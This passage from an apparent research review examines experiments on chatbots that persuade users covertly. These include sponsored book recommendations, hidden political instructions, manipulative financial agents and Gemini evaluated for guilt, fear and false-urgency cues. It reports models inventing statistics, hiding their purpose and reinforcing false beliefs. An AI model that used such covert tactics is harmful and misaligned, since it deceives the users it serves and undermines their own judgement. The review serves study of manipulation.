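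One possible reason is that the shoppers learned less. They knew the chatbot would promote certain books, but not that it had been told to "strongly nudge" them or to make those books sound much more attractive than the others. They may also have cared less, because someone who wants a good thriller may not mind that a publisher paid to promote it, while someone who opposes a tax has a position to defend.

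The chatbots' tactics also made the label a poor warning. They praised sponsored books, but they also added caveats to their descriptions of other books or kept those descriptions flat and perfunctory. These two ways of describing the other books were the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. If it is, a label draws attention to the sponsored book when much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of the other four.

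### Whether shoppers noticed, and whether they minded

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot persuaded strongly without disclosure, only 22% of people noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting.

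The score was highest in the labelled condition, but 35% is surprisingly low given that participants had a warning and could see the labels. Perhaps many saw that a book was sponsored without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased. Some may have thought that openly labelled promotion isn't bias.

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a choice between keeping the book and receiving a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot seemed to value their choices about as much as everyone else. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

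Participants decided again whether to keep the book after the researchers revealed the study's purpose and identified the sponsored books. This comes closer to measuring endorsement than any of the earlier experiments, because people could act on their answer. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points from roughly 38%, and about one in eight of those who had wanted it changed their minds. People who had used the search page did not change their minds to any significant extent.

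The measure is still a weak test of endorsement. A person can be glad to have a book and resent how the chatbot sold it to them. The figures also include people who had chosen a book that nobody was promoting, and who had less reason to reconsider. A better test would let people choose again with the help of an unbiased assistant. On the money-advice website, a user who keeps the recommended account instead of taking £1 shows only that they prefer the account to £1. They might not have chosen it after an honest comparison.

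The drop was equally large whether or not participants had seen the warning and labels. If participants had already learned what they cared about from the labels, the debriefing should have surprised them less, so "Sponsored" apparently left out something that some of them would have wanted to know.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People shopping for a book will ask a chatbot about books, but few people ask one about economic policy. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot with a hidden political aim can pursue it only when the subject comes up. Their 3,160 participants first used the assistant for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

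For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, but only in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used only an unmodified assistant. The last 632 also used the unmodified assistant, then had one final conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. When the researchers treated answers to a question about a monthly payment of $1,500 as votes, the covert campaign shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

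The final conversation was open only in the sense that the chatbot argued for its position at length. Velez and colleagues describe no notice telling participants about its instructions. Participants rated the chatbot as trying to persuade them 1.55 standard deviations more than after a neutral chat, but they worked this out from the conversation. The result therefore doesn't show that people are easier to persuade when they know the purpose.

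The covert assistant had far fewer chances to persuade. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the platform. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of its users, but in only 3.4% of conversations.

The rarity of the assistant's argument explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument's effect on people who did hear it was about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were not persuaded more.

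The mentions were also short. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had given the covert assistant an opening in the previous 24 hours, its effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. But these people were not a random group, and they may have been easier to persuade than the others.

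The earlier pilot on social media and mental health suggests that hiding an assistant's purpose does not prevent persuasion. Researchers paid people to discuss the subject with an assistant. The version with secret instructions shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The assistant's purpose was as hidden as in the main experiment, but people in the pilot spent a conversation on the subject.

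Users slightly noticed the covert campaign. They rated the assistant as somewhat more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that told its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing more users.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Political conversations with chatbots seem to be fairly rare outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

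Campaigns can start such conversations themselves, but few people may answer. Tadepalli describes one campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. Tadepalli also points out that the Republicans, who paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertisements by spending, did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence than the response rate, because too many other things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation.

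The field experiment may overstate what a company could achieve, because participants had a financial reason to keep talking, the researchers added features that created openings for persuasion, and they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. It may also understate it, because the researchers told the assistant to be restrained and changed only its system prompt. A company could train a model to be more persuasive or give it biased sources. An effect of about 1 percentage point, if it is real, could decide a close election.

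Chatbots have many more opportunities to persuade users in commerce than in politics, because users ask them for advice on what to buy. A hidden commercial purpose therefore seems a more immediate concern than a hidden political one, at least while people rarely ask chatbots about politics.

### Hidden purposes and subtle arguments

Some of these experiments changed only what users knew, and others changed only how the chatbot argued.

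| What the researchers compared | What users knew | How the chatbot argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chatbot with an AI label, with and without its intent disclosed | Different | The same | Attitude change of 6.3 points with disclosure, 13.1 without |
| Political chatbot, with and without a general warning | Different | Same goal of shifting views | Belief change 48% lower with the warning |
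| Persuasive book chatbot, with and without warning and labels | Different | Almost the same | 55.5% chose sponsored books with labels, 61.2% without (possibly chance) |
| Book chatbot persuading subtly or strongly | The same | Different | 40.7% chose sponsored books when it was subtle, 61.2% when it was strong |
| Basic income, brief mentions or one full conversation | No stated purpose in either | Different | 0.034 standard deviations for mentions, 0.36 for the conversation |

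In the book experiment, participants in both undisclosed conditions were equally uninformed, but they chose sponsored books at different rates. The rate was 61.2% when the chatbot was told never to mention sponsorship or its intent to persuade, and 40.7% when it was told to conceal its intent. When labels revealed the intent, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. This rate falls between the other two, so the experiment does not show that persuasion works better in the open.

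The subtle chatbot did worse because it argued less. It was instructed to avoid arousing suspicion and to keep its descriptions similar in length. It wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with 67 for the strong version, and it tailored its praise to the reader about half as often. Differences like these statistically explained most of the gap between the two chatbots.

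Hiding a purpose from users seems to make the same arguments more persuasive, at least in politics, because people have less reason to question them. But making the chatbot itself hide its purpose tends to weaken its arguments, because it has to give up tactics that would attract attention. An operator would therefore persuade the most people by letting the chatbot argue strongly without telling them why, as long as few of them noticed, as happened in the book experiment.

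### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. The chatbot would argue strongly with two groups and subtly with the other two, and only one group in each pair would learn its purpose beforehand. All four groups would have to take part at the same time. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and subtle chatbots a few weeks after the others, so the differences between those conditions could partly reflect differences between the people they recruited.

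As in the UK experiment, the chatbot should receive no information about what each person knew. Its strong and subtle versions should also present the same number of facts in about the same number of words. Otherwise, the experiment would again mix the effect of subtlety with the effect of saying less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that strong arguments move people by 12 points when their purpose is hidden and 6 when it is disclosed, while subtle arguments move them by 8 when their purpose is hidden. If disclosure reduces the 8 to 4, it halves both effects, so its impact has little to do with subtlety. If disclosure reduces the 8 to almost nothing, subtle persuasion depends on people not knowing its purpose, as we would expect on the hidden-influence view. If the figure stays at 8, perhaps people who expect persuasion look for a hard sell and relax when they don't find one.

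Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had roughly 500 people per group and estimated the effect of disclosure to within about 2.4 points. With similar precision, 2,000 people would be enough to distinguish these three results.

Testing good and bad arguments separately would show whether disclosure makes people more discerning or only more resistant to persuasion. Half the participants could hear accurate, balanced evidence and the other half a misleading selection. If disclosure cut the effect of the misleading selection from 12 points to 4, but that of the balanced evidence only from 12 to 10, it would mostly be protecting people from being misled. If it cut both effects to 6, people would be resisting accurate evidence as much as misleading evidence.

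## What users' trust and approval show

Suppose the money-advice website asks every user to rate its chatbot, and the average is 4.7 stars out of five. If the operator were accused of manipulating its customers, it could reply that thousands of adults have judged the conversation for themselves and that nobody else is entitled to overrule them. The strength of this defence depends on what users knew when they rated the chatbot, and on whether they would have given a worse one a lower rating.

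### Respect for users' judgement

People usually know more about their own needs than researchers do. Only the user can say whether a chatbot cleared up a question that had bothered them for months, or whether its second reminder was annoying or welcome. Ignoring what users say can also be disrespectful. If a user says that a chatbot helped them decide to see a doctor, and a researcher replies that they think so only because the chatbot persuaded them, the user could fairly ask what would count as an opinion of their own.

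People can approve or disapprove of a conversation without deciding what counts as manipulation. A regulator who condemned a chatbot as manipulative when nearly all its users liked it would have to rely on a definition that many philosophers reject.

Critics reply that the influence may have produced the approval, which is also a problem for endorsement. But as it stands, this reply would also discredit students' praise of a good teacher. Her influence produces their approval too, partly by teaching them what good teaching is, and people don't generally think this makes their praise worthless.

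The students' praise is evidence of good teaching because they would probably have been less pleased with a bad teacher. Similarly, approval of a chatbot is evidence of acceptable influence only if people would have approved less of unacceptable influence.

The ratings that Sabour and colleagues collected show how weak this evidence can be. Of the people who discussed a financial decision, 97.5% found the neutral agent helpful, and 87% said the same of an agent secretly steering them towards a bad option. Suppose we know that a user talked with one of these two agents and think each equally likely. If the user then says the agent was helpful, the probability that it was the manipulative one becomes

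0.87 / (0.87 + 0.975) = 47%.

So the praise lowered the probability only from 50% to 47%. A complaint would have been much more informative, raising it to 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.025) = 84%, though this figure is very rough because 2.5% of a group of about 40 people is one person. For emotional decisions, 87% and 86% found the two agents helpful, so neither praise nor complaints would have helped much to tell them apart.

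### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers rarely ask only whether people liked a chatbot. They use several measures, which can give different answers about the same conversation.

| Measure | What researchers ask or observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | "I feel comfortable about relying on this assistant for my decision" | Whether relying on it is wise |
| Competent trust | "This assistant is honest" | Whether it is honest |
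| Reliance | Whether people switch to the option the chatbot argued for | Whether that option is better |
| Perceived understanding | Whether people feel understood and connected | Whether the chatbot has understood them |
| Closeness | Which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best shows the relationship | Why they feel close |
| Perceived manipulation | Whether people think the chatbot tried to manipulate them | Tactics they did not notice |

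The two trust measures come from *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), in which participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The name "competent trust" is slightly misleading, because the scale's three items cover honesty, integrity and lack of bias, but not ability at tasks such as arithmetic.

Reliance is measured by what people do, so it doesn't depend on how well they can describe their own attitudes. But researchers can tell whether following a chatbot's advice was sensible only if they know the right answer. People who follow the advice might also have made the same choice without it.

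Perceived manipulation seems closest to what a regulator would want to know, but it may be the hardest measure to interpret. A scale for advertisements that Margaret Campbell published in 1995 includes an item on whether the advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways the respondent didn't like. The item combines noticing a tactic with minding it, so someone who noticed a tactic and didn't mind it may give the same answer as someone who noticed nothing.

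If manipulation is hidden influence, users should report the least manipulation from the best manipulators. A low score could then mean either that there was no manipulation or that users didn't notice it. Self-reports should be better at detecting open pressure, such as nagging, because it is hard to miss. They seem to be poor at detecting falsehoods, since falsehoods were almost unrelated to whether Hackenburg and colleagues' participants felt lied to.

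### When trust and decisions come apart

Developers often make chatbots friendly and have them refer to information about the user, assuming that people will trust them more. Yazan and colleagues tested how these two features affect persuasion. They told 407 adults in the UK about Harborview, an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. A group of experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

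They then asked questions of an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had secret instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or recommending a decision. The assistant gave every participant the same arguments but presented them in one of four ways. The warm version praised their questions and used emojis. The personalised version said it would explain things using their work, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

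| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Emotional trust (1–7) | Competent trust (1–7) | Switched from approval to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 60.3% |
| Personalised | 4.4 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 54.2% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 57.5% |
| Warm and personalised | 8.2 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 56.4% |

The last column gives the share of those who had first approved the budget. Participants rated the warm versions as warmer and the personalised ones as more tailored to them. But neither warmth nor personalisation significantly changed trust, and each on its own made the assistant less persuasive. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

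Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like a sales technique. The personalised answers were also about 21 words longer, and the additions had nothing to do with flood budgets, so they may have diluted the arguments. The experiment did not test either explanation. With only about 100 people per version, the pattern could be partly due to chance, and the experiment needs repeating before anyone uses the result to design a chatbot.

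People's decisions were not closely related to their trust or confidence. Overall, 57% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no significant differences between the versions. The study had no control group that reconsidered the decision without an assistant, so some of these people might have switched anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments caused many of the switches to rejection.

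Competent trust averaged 4.9, close to "somewhat agree". So participants tended to agree that the assistant was honest and gave unbiased information, although it had instructions to argue one side and not to reveal this. Their answers weren't unreasonable, since they had no way to know about the instructions. They were never told, even afterwards.

People who reported more familiarity with AI trusted the assistant's honesty less, but were more likely to follow it in rejecting the budget. They may have liked its arguments without caring much about the source. Whatever the reason, a user's stated scepticism seems to be poor evidence that a chatbot has not influenced them.

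Within each version, people with more competent trust were more likely to reject the budget. They answered the trust questions after deciding, so this doesn't show that trust led them to reject it. Someone who has just changed their mind on an assistant's word has a reason to conclude that the assistant is honest.

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found a similar gap when they varied a chatbot's personality. They instructed GPT-4o to raise money for an invented wildlife charity and gave it eight personalities by combining three pairs of traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic versions dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. The 360 participants lived in the EU or the UK and had given to charity before. Each chatted with one version for three minutes, then decided how much of an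 imaginary €10 to donate.

Participants trusted the pessimistic versions of the chatbot 0.22 points less than the optimistic ones, thought them 0.37 points less competent, and were in a clearly worse mood afterwards. They also donated slightly more after talking to the pessimistic versions, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and accounted for about 1% of the variation, so it may not be real. Still, the loss of trust doesn't seem to have produced a matching loss of donations.

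This is surprising because they also found that, among individual participants, each extra point of trust went with another €0.97 in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. People who already care about wildlife may both trust the charity's chatbot more and give more, so these correlations don't show that making a chatbot more trustworthy would increase donations. A gloomy chatbot could also reduce trust while making the animals' situation seem more urgent.

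Participants rated the rational versions of the chatbot 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones. The rational versions used more numbers, and the researchers had told all eight versions to make up realistic data or stories, so the higher competence ratings apparently came partly from invented statistics.

The results for authority are harder to interpret because many people did not recognise the trait. When 193 other participants tried to identify the chatbot's personality, 89% recognised its attitude, 74% its style of reasoning and only 59% its authority. Fewer than a quarter of those given an optimistic, submissive version identified it as submissive.

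The two experiments give a company little reason to rely on trust scores instead of observing what people do. The assistant that most influenced confidence in the experts was not significantly more trusted than the others, and the fundraisers that people trusted less collected at least as much as the more trusted ones. An important limit of both experiments is that nobody lost anything by deciding badly. People may match their actions to their trust more carefully when their own savings are at stake.

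### Feeling heard

People felt that computers understood them long before modern chatbots existed. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

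Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies to people's personal difficulties made them feel more heard than human-written replies did. But people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from an AI.

Feeling heard matters for persuasion because a friend who understands your situation gives better advice. Feeling heard by a chatbot is a good reason to give its advice more weight only if the feeling comes from real understanding rather than from the chatbot's manner.

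How pleasant users find a conversation can differ considerably from how well the persuader understands them. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes research in which people found conversations with GPT-4 more pleasant than those with human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with them more often and used more pleasantries. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the person they were talking to. If understanding someone starts with learning about them, the human persuaders did better at that first step.

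*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which researchers at the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford directly varied a chatbot's manner. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding it to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made the model seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotions and claiming experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

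Participants felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions of the model than by the cold ones, by 10.3 points out of 100, but rated the two kinds equally helpful. The friendly manner is the more natural explanation for this feeling, though a model could understand someone better without being more useful to them. Letting the model remember earlier conversations, which should have helped it understand people, had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

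### Why users let claims pass

Users may also seem content because they haven't argued. In experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026, people who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however", disagreed openly less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position than people who thought they were talking to a person.

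The proposed explanation for the effect is that defending a view makes people more attached to it. Someone who has to defend morning exercise against a sceptical partner, for example, thinks of new reasons for it. People who see no point in arguing with a machine don't strengthen their original view in this way, so it is easier to change.

Three further results support the explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could change its mind, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message that they could not answer.

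A competing explanation is that people trust an AI's motives more than a person's. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing messages they believe an AI wrote, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuasion than a person. If trust alone explained the AI's advantage in Tomaino's experiments, that advantage should have remained with the single message, since people can trust the author of a message they can't answer. But both findings could be correct, because people can be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it.

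If Tomaino is right, a polite transcript with no objections doesn't show that the user found the arguments convincing at the time, because they may have thought of an objection and not bothered to type it. If Tormala and Lu are right, the user's good opinion depends on a belief about the chatbot's motives, and that belief is false for the savings chatbot in variant A.

Doubting a chatbot's claims does not always protect people either. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (2026), Yeo, Jin and colleagues collected 3,360 deceptive arguments from four families of language models and sorted the tactics into eight strategies. They measured how much the strategies changed the opinions of 602 people. Participants were most vulnerable to manipulated information and to arguments that exploited uncertainty, particularly when the message contradicted what they already believed. Misusing authority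 and manipulating the topic also worked much better on people who disagreed at the start.

Part of this difference may arise because people who already agree with a message have less room on the scale to move towards it. Other differences between people are harder to explain that way. Those who knew little about a topic moved especially far in response to messages that manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. Among people who disagreed with the message, emotional manipulation and manipulative framing had more effect on those who didn't care much about the topic.

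These figures show which strategies persuaded people, not which ones they failed to notice. A smaller exercise, in which ten people thought aloud as they read, suggests how the two can differ. Some readers distrusted details, such as a statistic, but accepted the argument because the overall story seemed plausible. Some regarded the deceptive messages as logical information that broadened their perspective.

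That reaction is a problem for anyone who relies on approval. Readers who feel that a message has broadened their perspective would presumably rate it well, and they would be describing their experience accurately. People whom the message had persuaded might also answer "yes" if a questionnaire asked whether they had spotted anything suspicious. Ten people are far too few to show how common this reaction is.

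### Approval after a month

In most experiments, participants give ratings only once, a few minutes after the conversation. Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. Participants talked with one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about UK policy, and rated it each time.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. A little under half of this change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose scores fell by about 0.17 points per conversation. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose scores rose by 0.19 points per conversation. Early ratings therefore overestimated the later appeal of the relationship-seeking versions and underestimated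 that of the cold ones.

People preferred moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI to cold or extremely friendly ones, and also became most attached to the moderate versions.

Attachment grew as the pleasure declined. Participants rated how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Over the same period, their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and people can go on wanting a thing they enjoy less and less, as many smokers do.

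The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it seems, because most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal. Still, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health after four weeks, so the attachment did not seem to reflect an improvement in their lives.

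Approval and reliance differed even more clearly by conversation topic. People who discussed personal matters rated the model 4.3 points less helpful over the month than those who discussed policy, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included acting on its advice and wanting to talk over problems with it between sessions. The difference in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. An operator might take people's return with personal problems as a sign of satisfaction, even though they rated the model less helpful than people who discussed policy did.

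None of these models was trying to change anyone's mind about a particular issue, so the experiment does not directly test persuasion. It does show that ratings from the first day can be poor predictors of ratings on the twentieth. An operator that chose its chatbot based on first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy the friendlier one later.

### Ratings in real conversations

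Outside experiments, users often show approval by giving a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how these ratings relate to conversations that might leave people less able to run their own lives. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it than they otherwise would, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their view. Because a transcript seldom shows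 what happened next, the system mostly checked whether a conversation could lead to such results.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some, Claude confirmed people's elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. The users appeared to send the messages more or less unchanged and come back for the next one.

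Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment. It suggests that users' approval is not a reliable sign that an influence is harmless.

A few users seemed to regret sending messages that Claude had drafted, later writing things like "it wasn't me" or saying they should have trusted their own intuition. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them continued to rate the conversations well. This makes sense, because people can notice that a message didn't sound like them, but they don't know a belief is false while they still hold it.

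The comparison has weaknesses that a randomised experiment would avoid. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The problems were also concentrated in personal subjects, and people may give a thumbs-up more readily after a conversation about a break-up than after one about a spreadsheet, whatever the chatbot said.

There is also a case for trusting the users. Someone who struggles to write to a person they like may be right to want a script. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily disempowering, and say that their result could reflect a robust human desire to defer. An automated reader can't easily judge a stranger's authentic values from a single conversation. The case against trusting the users is much stronger for the false beliefs than for the love letters.

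Ratings also matter because developers train models on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts people's judgements for use in this training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored more disempowering replies above less disempowering ones. High approval could therefore partly reflect what a chatbot has learned to do to get it.

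### Ratings after full disclosure

Approval would be better evidence if people gave it knowing what the chatbot had done. The operator of the money-advice website could ask users for a rating, then show them the system prompt, the commission, every false or misleading statement in their conversation and the accounts the chatbot had left out. It could then ask for a second rating. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated a chatbot only slightly less warmly when they knew its intent, but they learned of that intent before the conversation and did not see a list of the chatbot's errors.

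Users' rating of a chatbot after the disclosure is hard to interpret without an honest chatbot for comparison. For example, users might rate an honest chatbot 78 out of 100 before the disclosure and 76 after it, and a commission-driven one 80 before and 52 after (these figures are invented). They would have slightly favoured the commission-driven chatbot at first, but clearly favoured the honest one after the disclosure. If both ratings fell to about 60 instead, users would probably be reacting to reading a system prompt, which few people have ever seen.

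If neither rating fell, that would count in the operator's favour. Its customers may not mind paying for advice through a commission, just as many people don't mind advertisements in a free newspaper. But they might instead be defending a decision they had already made. To check, the operator could give half the users the disclosure before they opened an account and the other half a week after. If the first group was much less happy with the chatbot, some of the second group's approval probably came from having already committed their money.

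As with consent, a short quiz would be more reliable than asking users how well informed they felt. The questions could cover the withdrawal penalty and how the recommended account compares with the best rival. If a user approves of everything in the system prompt but still thinks that withdrawals are free, their approval is based on a mistake about the account.

The operator could do all this with a few hundred customers and ask them again after a year, when the interest is due. It already knows its own instructions and commission, so it would only have to collect customers' views, the kind of evidence it has been citing in its defence.

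## Measuring manipulation by tactics and by effects

A company can also study its chatbot without asking customers what they thought of it, by counting how often it invents deadlines or tries to make people feel guilty, and by recording what people believe and do after talking to it. Researchers call the frequency of such tactics "propensity" and the resulting change in beliefs or behaviour "efficacy". A large Google DeepMind study measured both and found that they often don't rise and fall together. Developers therefore may not be able to test for manipulation just by reading transcripts, although that costs far less than a trial with thousands of people.

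### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction behind the two measures, between outcome harm and process harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Process harm occurs when the AI persuades someone by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, even if the result is good.

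On this view, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give a parent excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of them could know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI's output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it is likely to make the person's decision-making worse or less their own. None of these conditions depends on what the model intended, so the definition avoids the dispute about whether models have intentions.

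El-Sayed and colleagues advised developers to pay more attention to process harm. Developers often can't say in advance which outcomes will be harmful. For example, encouraging people to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. People agree more widely that manipulation is objectionable. El-Sayed and colleagues also argued that process harm tends to cause outcome harm, because people choose less well when something has undermined their reasoning. This is plausible, but it assumes that the tactics work.

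### The eight cues

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight tactics from the earlier paper after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. These manipulative cues are:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- "othering and maligning", such as unfairly blaming a group
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
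- making people doubt their own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list of eight cues leaves out flattery and selective evidence, both of which the 2024 paper discussed. The manipulative agents that Sabour and colleagues tested relied mostly on pleasant feelings and on diverting attention from drawbacks, and seldom used guilt or urgency, so counting the eight cues would have missed most of what those agents did.

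Some definitions are also stricter than others. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates, but an appeal to guilt counts even if the person has reason to feel guilty. A chatbot that accurately warned a user about an unreliable newspaper could count as creating doubt.

Akbulut and colleagues define overall cue propensity as

responses containing at least one cue ÷ all responses in the condition.

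If a chatbot sends 200 replies and 30 of them contain a cue, its propensity is 15%. A reply counts only once even if it combines guilt, fear and false urgency, and a gentle hint counts as much as a threat. The researchers also calculated a separate rate for each cue.

### Three ways of presenting one side

The model was Gemini 3 Pro. Participants judged a public policy, such as live facial recognition by police, or divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or chose between a stronger food supplement and a gentler one. For each task, a computer split the participants about equally among three conditions.

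Under explicit steering, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the prompt gave the model the same kind of goal without instructions to use the cues, and included instructions not to deceive participants or invent information. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. Participants in the control condition instead flipped over cards with one-sided information, such as six arguments on the same side of a policy.

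### How reliable the judge was

A second language model, given definitions and a few examples, checked every reply in the policy conversations for cues. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. It can read thousands of conversations cheaply, but researchers have to check its judgements against human ones.

Akbulut and colleagues first checked it on clear examples that outside academics had labelled. It classified 94.8% of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its positive classifications that were correct, was 92.8%. Its recall, the share of real cues it found, was 93.8%.

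The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, many of them borderline. It agreed with two human labellers only 57.3% of the time, and its precision fell to 69.9%. The researchers then asked experts to label a small sample and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people.

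Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, if conservative, idea of manipulation than ordinary people have. But 0.15 is very low, so it seems at least as likely that people have no shared idea of manipulation in borderline cases for a judge to learn.

Errors matter most when cues are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 replies contain a cue, and that a judge finds 38 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 960. It would flag 86 replies, a rate of 8.6% instead of the true 4%, and more than half of those flags would be mistakes.

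### How often the model used the cues

The judge found cues in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. A covert goal was apparently enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even when the model was instructed not to deceive.

A further test suggests that the 8.8% doesn't consist largely of errors like those in the example. The researchers had Gemini talk with language models playing participants, and this time they included a control in which they told Gemini only to help the other party decide. The judge flagged 1.9% of Gemini's replies in that control, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. So the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2% of ordinary helpful replies. Its errors may be more frequent on one-sided arguments, which look more like manipulation.

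The simulated conversations also produced more than twice as many cues as the real ones. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The gap is a reason to be cautious about any test that uses only simulated users.

### Measuring the effects

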